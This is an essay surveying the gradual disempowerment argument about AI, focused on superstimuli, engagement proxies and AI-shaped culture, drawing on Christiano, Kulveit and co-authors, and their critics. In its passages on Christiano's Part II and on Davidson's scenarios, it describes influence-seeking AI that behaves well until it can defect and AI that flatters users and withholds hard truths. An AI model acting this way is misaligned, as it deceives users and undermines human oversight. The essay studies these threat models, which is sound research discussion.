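# Superstimuli and captured attention in the gradual disempowerment argument about AI

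## Christiano's 2019 account: optimising what can be measured

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without a coordinated seizure of power by AI. Researchers who take the possibility seriously expect people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, mostly for sensible reasons, until human wishes make little difference to what happens. Part of their concern is about attention. Companies already train software to keep people watching, scrolling and replying, and more capable AI will probably do this better. This raises the question of whether AI can take control from people by giving them what holds their attention.

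Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave an early version of the gradual disempowerment argument in *What failure looks like*, a March 2019 post on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors wrote a longer version in 2025, with its own account of how culture could stop depending on people. Part I of Christiano's post, "You get what you measure", is the half that bears on attention.

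### Superstimuli, proxies and alignment

A superstimulus is an artificial stimulus that triggers a natural response more strongly than anything the response evolved for. The idea comes from the biologist Niko Tinbergen. A gull chick begs for food by pecking at the red spot on its parent's bill. In 1950 Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported that chicks peck faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at its tip, which looks little like a gull and supplies no food. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested why. She found little support for Tinbergen and Perdeck's own explanation, which relied on the angle from which a crouching chick first sees the bill. There was some evidence that the rod shares features with food that chicks prefer by instinct, but she could not rule out a mere by-product of the chick's nervous system.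 The effect is on firmer ground than its cause. (The textbook claim that chicks prefer a red spot to other colours is shakier. According to *Tinbergen revisited*, a replication study, Tinbergen's original data had chicks pecking more at a black one.)

Engagement is measured use of a product, such as minutes spent, clicks, replies or return visits. Social media feeds typically rank items by predicted engagement. The software estimates how likely a viewer is to take each of several actions, multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

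score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + … + wₙ × P(hide)

The weight on an unwelcome action such as hiding a post can be negative. The company that runs the feed presumably hopes that a high score means a satisfied viewer, but the software ranks posts by the score alone. The score is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what people care about. The chick has something like a proxy too, since it responds to "thin, red and striped" as a sign that food is coming. Arguments about captured attention usually involve both kinds of proxy, a metric that the company optimises and a cue that the person responds to.

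Wireheading means obtaining a reward signal, such as pleasure, directly and without the good it normally indicates, for example through an electrode in the brain. It goes a step further than a superstimulus, which still works through the senses.

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants. Christiano gave this definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), where he called the property simply "alignment". The definition covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or skill. An assistant who mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned, as long as the assistant was trying to get what that person wanted.

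### The steps of Part I

Christiano begins with the example of getting Bob to vote for Alice. Someone with this goal can try many kinds of persuasion and keep the ones that work, or build a predictive model of Bob and search for actions that lead him to vote for her. Either method works for any goal that people can easily measure over a short period. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder. The helper can't tell from early results whether the help was any good, so they have to understand what they are doing and why it should lead to a better outcome.

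He then pairs goals that are easy to measure with goals that are hard to measure: persuading someone versus helping them figure out what is true (a pair he credits to Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk), raising someone's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live a good life, and reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime. The measurable goals have some value because they usually move together with the goals they stand for; otherwise nobody would have adopted them.

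Institutions already favour what they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search over far more possible actions. Tobias Baumann, a commenter, asked why AI would make this old human problem worse. Christiano replied that "ML" largely refers to a few technologies that either "try a bunch of things and do more of what works" or choose whatever a model predicts will work. He agreed that AI need not work this way. This part of the argument therefore depends on how people build AI systems, and it would no longer hold if they had a reliable way to train them towards goals that are hard to measure. Christiano added that finding one would, in some real sense, require solving alignment.

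Christiano clarified the mechanism about two years later, in comments on Richard Ngo's post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*. In his account, people use trial and error, picking a system by its results because they cannot see how it reasons, though the system itself may understand its task very well. Firms, governments and individuals pursue a mixture of goals, and those with measurable goals succeed more often and come to control a growing share of resources. He expects measurable goals to become easier to pursue relative to other goals, but does not assume that competition gets fiercer.

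Christiano predicts that people will try to harness this power by building proxies for what they care about, and that these proxies will diverge from those goals over time. His leading example is corporate profit, which roughly measures the value a firm delivers to its customers. For a long time, making things people want may be the best way for a firm to profit, but a wide enough search will find more profitable methods. Eventually, Christiano writes, profit mostly means "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft". He also expects investors who try to use their profits to affect the world to end up among advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact, and police forces to create a false sense of security and suppress complaints. Most of these measures depend on somebody's perception, which turns out to be easier to change than the underlying facts.

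For a while people cope by noticing the problem, improving the proxy and adding ad hoc restrictions. But as the system grows more complex, these repairs become too hard for human reasoning and need their own trial and error, which also pursues something easy to measure, perhaps over a longer period. Eventually the combined effect of millions of optimisers with simple goals works against large attempts at reform. Part I depends heavily on this step, because without it regulators and engineers could fix the faults it describes one after another. Yet Christiano supports this step with the least detail and gives no case of a repair that went this way.

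In the last step, people lose the ability to steer society. People who think and talk about the future they want now have a powerful influence on where society goes. Christiano expects that influence to weaken relative to reasoning honed by trial and error. In the exchange with Ngo, he accepted that AI would also help people to steer, but he claims that their share of influence will shrink, which can happen while everyone benefits. There may be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, because they really will be getting richer for a time, and a state that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily. In an interview with Filan (2021), he compared humanity to a very rich person who gives subordinates instructions that are never carried out and can't work out whom to hold accountable.

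### Applying it to attention

Christiano's post mentions neither superstimuli nor engagement metrics, so applying Part I to attention is an inference, though a short one. His account already includes manipulated consumers, and a company can count minutes watched the same day, whereas any benefit to the viewer may take years to show, if it ever does. In a review of the post, the LessWrong user niplav described current attention-grabbing systems as a variant of Part I, while admitting to having done no research on the matter. Mishra, in *Irresistible by Design*, applies Tinbergen's concept to AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner. He argues that they offer patience and approval without the friction of a real relationship, and that they adapt to each user. His case is mostly an analogy, but it suggests why the manipulation might work on people, which Part I does not.

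This example and its numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism. A feed ranks items only by minutes watched. "Worth" means what an item does for the viewer's life, which the feed does not measure.

| Item | Source | Minutes watched | Worth to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | Human-made | 20 | +8 |
| Comedy | Human-made | 30 | +10 |
| Personalised serial | Generated | 90 | +2 |
| Companion that discourages leaving | Generated | 150 | −5 |

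While the feed holds only human-made items, the rule picks the comedy, which is also the best item available, so there is little reason to complain about the metric. When the company adds the generated items, the same rule picks the companion, the worst of the four. The viewer goes from +10 to −5 because the search now covers a wider range of items, even though the viewer's tastes haven't changed.

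Repairs are of limited help. If the company bans the companion, the rule selects the serial instead, which is still eight points worse for the viewer than the comedy. If the company adds a satisfaction survey, the survey is another proxy, and a generator can learn to make items that lead people to give high ratings. This is the difference Christiano describes between reported satisfaction and a good life.

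The example assumes that a generator can find items that hold people for hours and leave them worse off, and that viewers accept whatever the feed ranks first. It also stops at harm to a viewer. For a society to lose control this way, the captured hours and altered judgements would have to weaken people's control over markets, politics and culture, and people would have to be unable to change the rule once they saw the damage.

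Christiano did not regard an ordinary feed as a strong case. When Ngo suggested that Facebook's news feed steers the future, weakly, towards political polarisation, he replied that it does so about as much as a toaster steers the world towards more toast. Any polarisation is a side effect of short-term choices, and a better feed would not be better at producing it. He thought A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different groups of users and keeps the version that scores higher, came much closer to steering the future. Extended to more users and longer periods, such testing would push the future towards whatever the company selects for. By this standard, if the company selects for engagement, the repeated selection of whatever raises it deserves more attention than any single ranking.

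### What the post leaves out

Part II of the post is about AI systems that seek influence. Training might favour such systems because doing well on the training objective is a good way to gain influence. They could behave well until society could no longer recover from many of them failing together, and then stop cooperating. Christiano calls this ending "going out with a bang".

Christiano presents both parts as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", but in the comments he said his median outcome was that people solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even if they fail, he expected them typically to avoid the most overt disasters for a time. Much would happen in that time, but he agreed that a robot takeover might follow within about a year, mostly because AI would speed everything up. Of two other researchers who commented, Rohin Shah somewhat expected even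 Part I to be solved by default, while Carl Shulman thought the halfway world it describes was unstable, so that people would either largely reverse the damage or lose control almost entirely. Although Christiano thought success more likely than failure, he told Filan in 2021 that he guessed the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

The condition matters particularly for attention. Wei Dai thought the post had missed several scenarios, including one in which "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane" (memes here are ideas that spread from mind to mind). Christiano considered this a different problem, not related to intent alignment as such. Dai objected that it looked like an extreme case of getting what we can measure, the subject of Part I.

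Dai has a point. Under the definition of intent alignment, a feed that tries to maximise viewing time because the company operating it wants that is aligned, whatever happens to the viewer. Captured attention could therefore spread even if the problem Christiano set had been solved. His own example of firms that profit by manipulating consumers does not fit clearly inside or outside that problem. He told Filan that, of the risks of the transition to AI that are not alignment failures, he was most scared of damage to the process by which people work out what they want and how to live together. He said AI would change how people talk to each other and think about those questions, and that a society that had gone down a bad path would by then be happy with where it was.

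## Kulveit and co-authors' 2025 account: culture that no longer depends on people

Jan Kulveit and his five co-authors examined that process, which they call culture, in their January 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that culture, the economy and the state all serve people tolerably well partly because none of them can run without people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe them and pass them on. AI could remove that need by supplying the labour and thought more cheaply. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, would have little reason to give its citizens a say.

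In *Position*, a shorter version of their account for the machine learning conference ICML, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish this implicit dependence from explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice, and expect AI to weaken both. They argue that this could happen even if each AI system were aligned with its designers' intentions. Christiano's scenario, by contrast, begins with a failure of intent alignment.

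### Why harmful ideas have had a limit

A cultural variant is an idea, practice, belief or work that spreads from mind to mind and competes with others. Some variants help the people who carry them, as a good way of storing grain does, but a variant can also spread by exploiting its carriers, as a chain letter does. Kulveit and his co-authors point out that the harm a variant could do was limited, because a belief that ruined its community disappeared along with the people who held it.

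Kulveit develops this point in a later essay, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, Nongqawuse, had a vision that the ancestors would rise and drive out the British if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and within a year or so about 40,000 people had starved. Nobody seems to hold the belief today because, Kulveit argues, it destroyed the community that held it.

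He compares this to a trade-off in epidemiology. A pathogen that kills its hosts quickly has little time to spread. In simplified form:

new carriers per carrier = b × T

Here b is the number of people a carrier convinces each year, and T is the number of years the carrier keeps doing so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mild belief has b = 2 and T = 10, so each carrier produces 20 more. A destructive version makes its carriers more fervent, with b = 6, but ruins them within a year, so each produces only 6 and the mild version spreads more. If AI systems spread the belief instead, and continue for ten years whatever happens to people, each carrier of the destructive version produces 60, compared with 20 for the mild one. Kulveit compares this to a virus that lives mainly in one species and occasionally infects another. Nothing limits how deadly the virus can be to the second species,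 because it doesn't need those hosts.

In an early, harmless example from May 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, an idea it had taken from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. This is hardly a case of machine culture, since a human was part of the loop, but human cooks would probably not have kept passing on the recipe by themselves.

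One reader of the essay pointed out that there are more than nine million Xhosa today, so the survivors presumably dropped the prophecy because it had visibly failed. Bad ideas can therefore end without killing off their carriers, provided that people notice the failure and can still act on it. The same reader thought the argument proved too much, since most of the world's ideas do not need Xhosa minds, yet world culture has not evolved to destroy the Xhosa. Another replied that such a culture would be indifferent to them rather than hostile. The objection has some force, because in the example above the destructive belief wins among AI systems only because it started with a higher b. Losing the limit makes ruinous culture possible, but it would not be likely without some further cause.

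The limit also constrains captured attention less than it constrains prophecies. A feed that sells advertising and a companion app that charges a subscription both need users who are alive and have money to spend, so the old limit still applies to them. But it always allowed ideas that wasted much of people's lives, because it ruled out only those that destroyed whole communities.

### What spreads, and how fast

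Kulveit and his co-authors argue that AI could have two distinct effects on culture, changing what culture selects for and making it evolve faster.

Until recently, people made nearly all the choices about which songs to sing again and which slogans to repeat. As AI systems do more of the writing, recommending and conversing, variants that suit AI systems gain an advantage, whether or not they suit people. In an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said he expects AI systems with their own views to talk directly to one another and develop norms that may be hostile to people. He also expects people to talk to machines so much that these conversations become a new way for ideas to spread. Whoever controls how ChatGPT frames a controversial topic, he said, more or less sets the default answer. He compared this to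 earlier fights over Wikipedia pages. Another cause, he said, has little to do with AI. Societies are richer than they used to be and share more of a single global culture, so bad norms no longer threaten a group's survival as they once did.

The speed of change matters even if AI systems still optimise only for human appeal. A company can have AI generate many versions of a story, a game or a companion's manner and run A/B tests on them all. Kulveit and co-authors worry that this testing will find psychological weaknesses faster than people develop "cultural antibodies", the norms, habits and warnings that help a society resist a harmful pattern. These take time to develop because people have to suffer the harm, trace it to its cause and convince others, which took decades with cigarettes. If a product changes every week, a warning may describe a version that no longer exists.

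For superstimuli, speed is the more important of the two changes because it requires only a company that wants attention and a fast way to search for what gets it. This can happen even if AI systems have no culture of their own and ideas still need human hosts. Duvenaud gives clickbait and short videos as existing examples of the problem. Viewers often regret the time they spend, and producers know what they are making, but any producer who switches to long educational videos loses views. Giving every producer an aligned AI would not change what the market rewards.

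AI could also help people develop antibodies faster. An assistant that served its user well could point out a manipulative design on first sight. Duvenaud regards this kind of help as the biggest reason for hope, though he doubts that it will be enough. People can all see a bad outcome coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War, and governments or companies may not let the public have assistants that are entirely on the public's side. He told 80,000 Hours that it was not at all clear which force would dominate. The argument therefore depends on whether search uncovers weaknesses faster than people learn to guard against them with AI's help, and the authors don't estimate either rate.

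### The paragraph on superstimuli

*Gradual Disempowerment* discusses superstimuli in only one short paragraph, in section 3.4.5 on absolute disempowerment. Disempowerment is relative when people live well but have less and less influence, and absolute when they can no longer secure even their basic interests. According to this paragraph, AI-made superstimuli could direct human energy towards goals useful to AI systems and reduce people to passive consumers of culture.

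These fates differ because someone who watches generated serials all day does little for anybody, including AI systems, while someone who campaigns for a chatbot is active on its behalf. Duvenaud gave an example of such campaigning. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to retire an older model, GPT-4o, but many users had formed intense relationships with GPT-4o and the company could not ignore their protests. Duvenaud said that nobody had planned this and that it ended with people directing more resources to the model. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pressed him, he agreed that this was not disempowerment in itself, since the users wanted more of GPT-4o and got it. The episode is better evidence that attachment to an AI system can influence a company than that the attachment does harm.

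Kulveit's later essay puts more weight on redirected energy than on passivity. He does not think mass self-destruction on the Xhosa pattern is the most likely danger. He finds it more plausible that people will come to hold ideas which persuade them to pour resources into spreading those same ideas through AI. When a reader asked for concrete cases, he listed several:

- People come to see AI systems as humanity's rightful successors and give them resources.
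- People agree to upload their minds to computers, with unclear results.
- People "merge" with AI in a way that leaves them as puppets.
- People plug themselves into experience machines, which supply pleasant experiences in place of a real life, and stop caring about reality.
- An AI-shaped culture gradually restricts human autonomy in the name of preventing harm.
- Ideologies that claim to have solved morality ask people to sacrifice resources for fairly random ends.

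Only the experience machine on this list works mainly through pleasure. The others work largely through belief, so a person who resisted every addictive product could still fall for one of them. The reader found the list useful but disagreed that it described a special crisis. People already vary widely in how badly they use their wealth, and the reader saw losing it to an AI-made ideology as another example of that variation.

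"Gradual Disempowerment" comes closest to discussing wireheading in section 2.4.3, on the economy, which mentions cheap virtual worlds and pleasure drugs. But the harm it describes is people's loss of influence, and pleasure is only one way to bring that about. People could also lose their influence while bored, in love, or convinced that they were doing right. The paper doesn't object to people enjoying what AI makes for them, and it describes the milder, relative outcome as "not obviously bad in and of itself". A population that preferred AI-made films and AI friends might be content for a long time. But if the films and friends later changed for the worse, people would by then have little power to change them back.

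The ICML version, *Position*, is eleven pages long, and neither its abstract nor its lay summary mentions superstimuli, although the lay summary lists companionship among the functions in which machines may outcompete people. Superstimuli look more like an illustration of the argument than a step in it, because the claims about selection and speed would stand without them.

### Links to the economy and the state

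Kulveit and co-authors argue that people who still controlled the economy and the government could not rely on them to repair a damaged culture, because each system affects the others. Firms that profit from replacing people with AI have a reason to make the replacement respectable, and as their profits grow they have more to spend on shaping public opinion and policy. Users also help make it respectable, without any company directing them. Someone with an AI partner has a personal interest in reducing the stigma of such relationships, and any reduction makes it easier for the next person to start one.

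A government could take control of culture to stop this, but people would then have to rely on the state to keep culture serving their interests. *Position* argues that a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to do so. It adds that AI may give states unprecedented influence over culture, which could make it harder for citizens to organise against them.

Duvenaud thinks culture matters most while people still have formal power. As long as human votes or vetoes count, there is strong selection for whatever changes the minds of the people who hold them. Once people lose those powers, there may be little pressure to disempower them further.

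Wiblin also raised AI risk researcher Tom Davidson's objection that people who keep their wealth will remain the main customers for culture, so producers will go on making what those customers like. Duvenaud accepted that a niche for human-friendly culture would last as long as people had resources, but he expects it to be small compared with the activity between machines, and easy for that larger economy to crush. The claim about AI systems' own culture therefore depends heavily on the claim about the economy. The speed argument depends on it less, because rich customers' choices protect them only if the search has not already shaped what they want. Kulveit makes a similar point about politics when he says that the Xhosa, given a vote, would have voted to kill their cattle. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, suggests an intermediate stage in which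 teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, even though the teams' work departs from human values.

### Measuring a loss that people may not feel

Kulveit writes that gradual disempowerment "will probably feel fine" from the inside. He expects people to develop a culture that explains why handing the future to AI is moral progress. In *Memetic Capture*, a workshop paper from outside the original group, Sahoo (2026) calls cultural disempowerment self-concealing because people judge their culture by preferences that the culture gave them. If this is right, public contentment is not evidence that people are still in control or that they have lost control, so support for the theory has to come from other evidence.

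*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that researchers track the share of widely consumed content that AI mainly creates, how common and deep relationships between people and AI become, and how the routes by which culture spreads are changing. These figures would show how far AI has entered culture. They would show less about who directs it, since an author can use AI to write exactly the book she had in mind, and people can make clickbait videos without any AI.

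Kulveit and co-authors stress that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises four broad steps that Duvenaud has since suggested in a *Guardian* article: tracking AI's influence, overseeing and regulating it, strengthening people's ability to organise, and learning how to steer civilisation, though the last mostly restates the problem.

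Sahoo offers a more detailed scheme. "Memetic capture" is Sahoo's term for a process in which AI displaces the means by which communities make, select, pass on and contest culture, until people can no longer recognise what has happened. To the authors' concern with speed, Sahoo adds bias in training data, which favours dominant languages and groups, and a feedback loop in which AI output becomes training data for later systems. The proposed remedy starts with an index of human influence:

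index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

Citizens' assemblies would set the weights, which add up to 1. Production is the human-made share of what people watch and read, and selection is the share of curation decisions that people meaningfully oversee. Participation is the share of social time that people spend with other people. Diversity compares the variety of AI-made culture with that of human culture. For an AI companion, a low score could lead to limits on designs that exploit loneliness, or to a duty to refer dependent users to human help.

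The index has the same weakness as the simpler measures. An hour with a chatbot lowers the participation score by the same amount whether it leaves the user manipulated or better able to talk to a friend. The main trigger for a review is a fall of more than a set amount within twelve months, so a slow decline could go unreviewed, although Sahoo also allows for fixed warning thresholds. Sahoo does not fully resolve what to do when a community freely chooses more AI in its culture and so lowers its score, but would respect the choice and try to keep it reversible.

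## Why other alignment researchers doubt it, and the replies

Several alignment researchers accept that AI will get better at exploiting human weaknesses but doubt that whole societies will lose control as a result. Some argue that people whose attention is captured fall behind everyone else, which limits how far the problem can go. Others expect aligned AI to warn people about the damage and help them undo it.

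### Whether capture limits itself

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) agrees with Kulveit and his co-authors that ruinous ideas will be less constrained once economies can run without people. He also grants that AI already exploits psychological weaknesses, citing TikTok. But he expects exploited people to do visibly badly and to lose status and economic influence, while people who choose culture that helps them flourish do visibly well. He expects others, including later generations, to copy those who flourish. Davidson calls his notes very rough and says this is not a knock-down argument.

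He also expects people who keep their wealth to go on deciding what sells, a point Duvenaud partly accepted. An ideology that favours human extinction would sell badly because people have strong instincts against dying. Even a culture that AI systems developed among themselves would face some of this pressure, since people would rather deal with systems that are good for them.

Kulveit replied under the post that this argument treats consumers' preferences as given. He thinks culture largely creates those preferences, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it, and demand is not an independent check. His example was right-wing political discussion on US Twitter, where people in India and Pakistan run influential anonymous accounts. These people often have almost no economic power and live mainly on what their posts earn, but Kulveit says they influence what Elon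 Musk thinks, even though Musk is more than ten million times richer.

Davidson answered that humans will own the AI systems that produce culture, and so will still control what shapes people's preferences. He also thought that Musk's bad ideas had generally made Musk less powerful, and that Musk remained exceptionally productive. Culture would not select for a meme that kept Musk constantly addicted to his phone.

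Human ownership of AI systems does little to protect viewers. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf asked why people already farm clickbait, and imagined the owners of future AI systems as shareholders in a company that competes to produce as much of it as possible. Those shareholders would control their AI, but everybody else would still watch the clickbait it made.

Davidson's point about the phone is stronger, but it covers only compulsive use, which takes up hours and harms work and health in ways other people can see. A harmful belief can leave its holder as productive as before, and may even raise their status among people who share it. Loss of status is therefore probably a better defense against addictive products than against ideologies, and most of the dangers on Kulveit's list of AI-shaped ideas work through belief.

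Even with addictive products, people have to copy those who flourish faster than the products capture new users. A simple model shows why. Let x be the captured share of the population. Each year products capture a fraction c of the people who are still free. Captured people escape by copying free people, so their rate of escape is r multiplied by the free share, 1 − x. Then:

yearly change in x = c(1 − x) − r·x(1 − x) = (1 − x)(c − r·x)

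If c is smaller than r, the captured share settles at c/r. With r = 0.5, c = 0.1 leaves a fifth of people captured and c = 0.3 leaves three fifths. Once c reaches r, nearly everyone is eventually captured, because too few flourishing people remain to copy. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how Davidson's counter-pressure could be real and still too weak to offset a fast enough search for human weaknesses. His appeal to later generations also implies a slow response. Elsewhere in the notes, he says that radical cultural change often comes when an older generation dies off, and he does not expect that to happen in a world with advanced AI. If so, recovery would be slower too.

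The argument about demand depends on people keeping their money. Davidson expects them to, because people will own capital and AI can invest it for them. Firms could copy AI workers as fast as they could build computers, which would push AI wages down towards the cost of running the systems and leave AI with little to spend. Governments could tax whatever was left to AI. David Duvenaud was less confident that ownership would be enough. He told Wiblin that English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings went from having absolute power to being figureheads.

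A commenter under Davidson's post objected that kings did not lose their power gradually. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up their remaining power because they had seen what happened to the others. On this reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent AI takeover than gradual disempowerment. The objection does not apply to the aristocrats, who fell behind without a revolution, though many of them stayed rich for generations.

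In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a February 2025 post, Kulveit uses the term "shell games" for answers that rely on another part of society to keep people in control. When he says that automation will weaken people economically, someone replies that the state will redistribute the money. When he says that the state will need its citizens less, someone replies that culture and democracy will restrain it. Each reply is reasonable, but AI reduces the need for people in the economy, the state and culture at once. Davidson's argument fits this pattern because it relies on human wealth to keep culture in order.

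Davidson reasonably asked why three systems that start out good and reinforce one another would not keep one another good. Mutual reinforcement explains how a decline spreads, but something else has to start it. In the same exchange, he accepted that ordinary economic competition could produce a culture that favoured handing power to AI, even if people kept their wealth. He worried about this mainly if the AI was misaligned.

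The commenter who wrote about kings also argued that engagement saturates. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because few writers were as witty, and a flatterer with equal wit would probably have been more popular. AI could give anyone that wit. Suppose pro-human groups fund 1% of the AI systems that generate content and pro-AI groups fund the other 99%. If that small share is enough to make content nearly as engaging as possible, both sides' content will be about equally engaging, and people can choose the message they prefer.

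This is a good argument against the fear that the side with more computers automatically wins every debate. It is weaker against superstimuli, because a pro-human serial that keeps someone watching for six hours takes up as much of their time as a rival's would. It also assumes that pro-human groups would use the same techniques as their rivals, and that people's preferences would still be sound when they chose between the two sides, so Kulveit's point about preferences applies here too.

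A different commenter, on the LessWrong post that introduced the paper, agreed that AI will produce better-tailored content and artificial friends, but could not see how this would completely fool everyone about the state of the world. If people were starving while the state built gold statues of AI gods, the commenter argued, a politician could presumably win by promising to stop building them. And if the media had already persuaded 10% of the population to prefer the statues, the other 90% would have had a warning. The commenter asked for one simple story, even a caricature, in which every step was plausible.

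Davidson wrote something close to this while trying to make the best case for the other side. In his story, nobody starves, but human influence shrinks to almost nothing. People come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend resources on their own projects, and say they don't care what happens in twenty years. They buy subtly addictive assistants that flatter them and play down any loss, and they treat warnings as attacks on their status. Davidson thought changes this large were unlikely, and his story requires AI that is misaligned, though not power-seeking. Still, the story weakens the objection, because people need to be wrong only about the distant future, and they have little reason to check their beliefs about it. The objection is much stronger against absolute disempowerment, because people would notice if they were going hungry.

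### Whether aligned AI would be enough

In a 2019 comment on Christiano's *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman predicted that anyone with fairly aligned AI would immediately use it to make AI more aligned, and that people would collectively "largely reverse things like Facebook click-maximization manipulation". Rohin Shah was optimistic for a similar reason. He thought Part I of Christiano's argument seemed to assume that human reasoning stays as powerful as it is now, when people could use capable AI to improve it.

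Davidson adds that millions of AI systems, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people, could spend years working on alignment while gradual disempowerment played out. He thinks they would probably either be aligned enough to keep improving their own alignment or so badly misaligned that an AI takeover would be the main danger. He allows that a state between the two might persist, but finds it less plausible.

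Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised the objection in an early 2025 comment on the paper by Kulveit and his co-authors. He doubted that their scenario was plausible if developers could align individual AI systems with their designers' intentions at little extra cost (a low "alignment tax"). Shareholders, board members and officials could then ask AI how a proposed arrangement would affect their own power, and reject it if it would end that power. Ordinary selfishness would be enough to make them do this, without any coordination. Greenblatt could imagine powerful people deluding the public, but he did not believe they would go without AI advice until their own organisations had deluded them too.

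Greenblatt's argument is strongest for people who already have power and is less reassuring for ordinary users of addictive products. He accepted that super-persuasion or other cultural forces might make people "go crazy" even after developers had solved alignment.

Kulveit's main reply, in *Shell Games and Flinches*, is to ask how anyone would come to have a superhuman AI aligned to them personally. On the current path, a powerful company or government will have built it, and weaker AI systems will already have changed that institution's incentives. Whom the AI is aligned to matters for Shulman's prediction because a social media company could use a fully intent-aligned AI to maximise clicks. Reversing the manipulation requires AI that works for the users, or for somebody else who wants the manipulation to stop.

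Part of the dispute concerns the meaning of "aligned", but agreeing on a definition would not settle it. Kulveit says the argument does not depend on misalignment if "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, but that it would if the word meant that AI did what humanity would want after ideal reflection. Davidson replied that even under the weaker definition he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

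Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, questioned whether advice would help people who lack the wisdom to want it. His "Law of Conservation of Wisdom" holds that an AI which satisfies unwise people's preferences will not create new wisdom. When someone's preferences conflict, an AI can change what the person wants by drawing attention to one consequence or another. For example, someone may want to watch another episode tonight but also want to read more this year, and an assistant could follow either preference by suggesting the episode or mentioning the unread book. If that person later regrets a year of television, it doesn't prove that the AI ignored what they wanted.

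Byrnes argued both sides without settling on one. Developers could build AI that gives more weight to the preferences people would endorse on reflection. But the wisdom would then come from the developers, and people who are not yet wise would still decide which AI to build and use. Such a system would also change its users by design, which is awkward for anyone whose safety plan is to keep humans in control.

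This is probably too strong as a general law. An assistant can tell willing users something they didn't know, such as how many evenings a particular app has taken up, and some people will act on it. The claim holds better for people who would rather not be told. Duvenaud worries that governments or companies may withhold assistants that are fully on the public's side, but that is a separate problem, because Byrnes's point would apply even if everyone had such an assistant.

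Kulveit agreed that conflicting values were a serious problem. He thinks an AI that starts with contradictory values and repeatedly extends them can end up with almost any values, including very bad ones. But he admitted that current AI systems already do a lot of this, and that the results sometimes seem "surprisingly sane".

Perhaps only some people need to listen. Another participant in the thread borrowed a calculation that Christiano had made about influence over the long-term future. If AI systems hold 1% of resources and spend all of it on gaining influence, while humans hold 99% and spend only a tenth of it that way, the AI share of influence is:

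1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%

That is about nine times its share of resources, but people keep most of the influence. The participant suggested that people who ignore good advice might suffer a similar one-time loss of influence, while those who follow it keep theirs. If only 1% of people listened, human influence over the future might fall a hundredfold without disappearing.

The reply was that some problems can be solved only if almost everyone cooperates. If half of all decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty against reckless competition and the other half refuse, the competition continues. Captured attention is partly this kind of problem. A person with a good assistant can spend fewer evenings on superstimuli without anyone else's help, but they cannot change what the market rewards, and other people's votes still affect them.

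Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for disempowerment with alignment solved. In his version, buyers prefer AI that flatters them, their actions and their political side. Developers sell what people like now, so AI stops telling them hard truths even when they would benefit later. Truthful AI can also make its developer look bad, so firms may stop selling it. If a firm doesn't want to admit this even internally, its owners and employees lose access to truthful AI too. Governments also want flattery, and nobody is warned as the danger approaches. A few people might still find truthful AI, but the majority could treat their arguments as attacks or outvote them.

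He found this more convincing than he had expected, but it did not change his mind. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and he thinks this truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees would have good reasons to want honest AI for themselves, and a firm could use it internally whatever it sold to the public. These replies make it harder to believe that everyone at the top would be deceived. They apply less to customers, who could go on buying flattery even if the people selling it were not deceived.

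Much then depends on whether caution costs something once or all the time. Greenblatt compared two AI companies, one of which cares only about winning, while the other also wants its people to stay in control. Either may start with a lead of up to three months. If the careful company spends a month on alignment, with an even chance of success, its chance of both winning and staying in control is:

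(2/6) × (1/2) = 1/6

Without the delay, and with alignment already solved, it would have had an even chance. That is a large loss, but Greenblatt thinks the company suffers it only once, and that afterwards its AI can compete as hard as anyone's. The participant he was arguing with expected safety to remain a disadvantage. The second view seems closer to the truth for attention. A company that gives up its most compelling feature can lose users to a rival month after month, however well it has aligned its AI.

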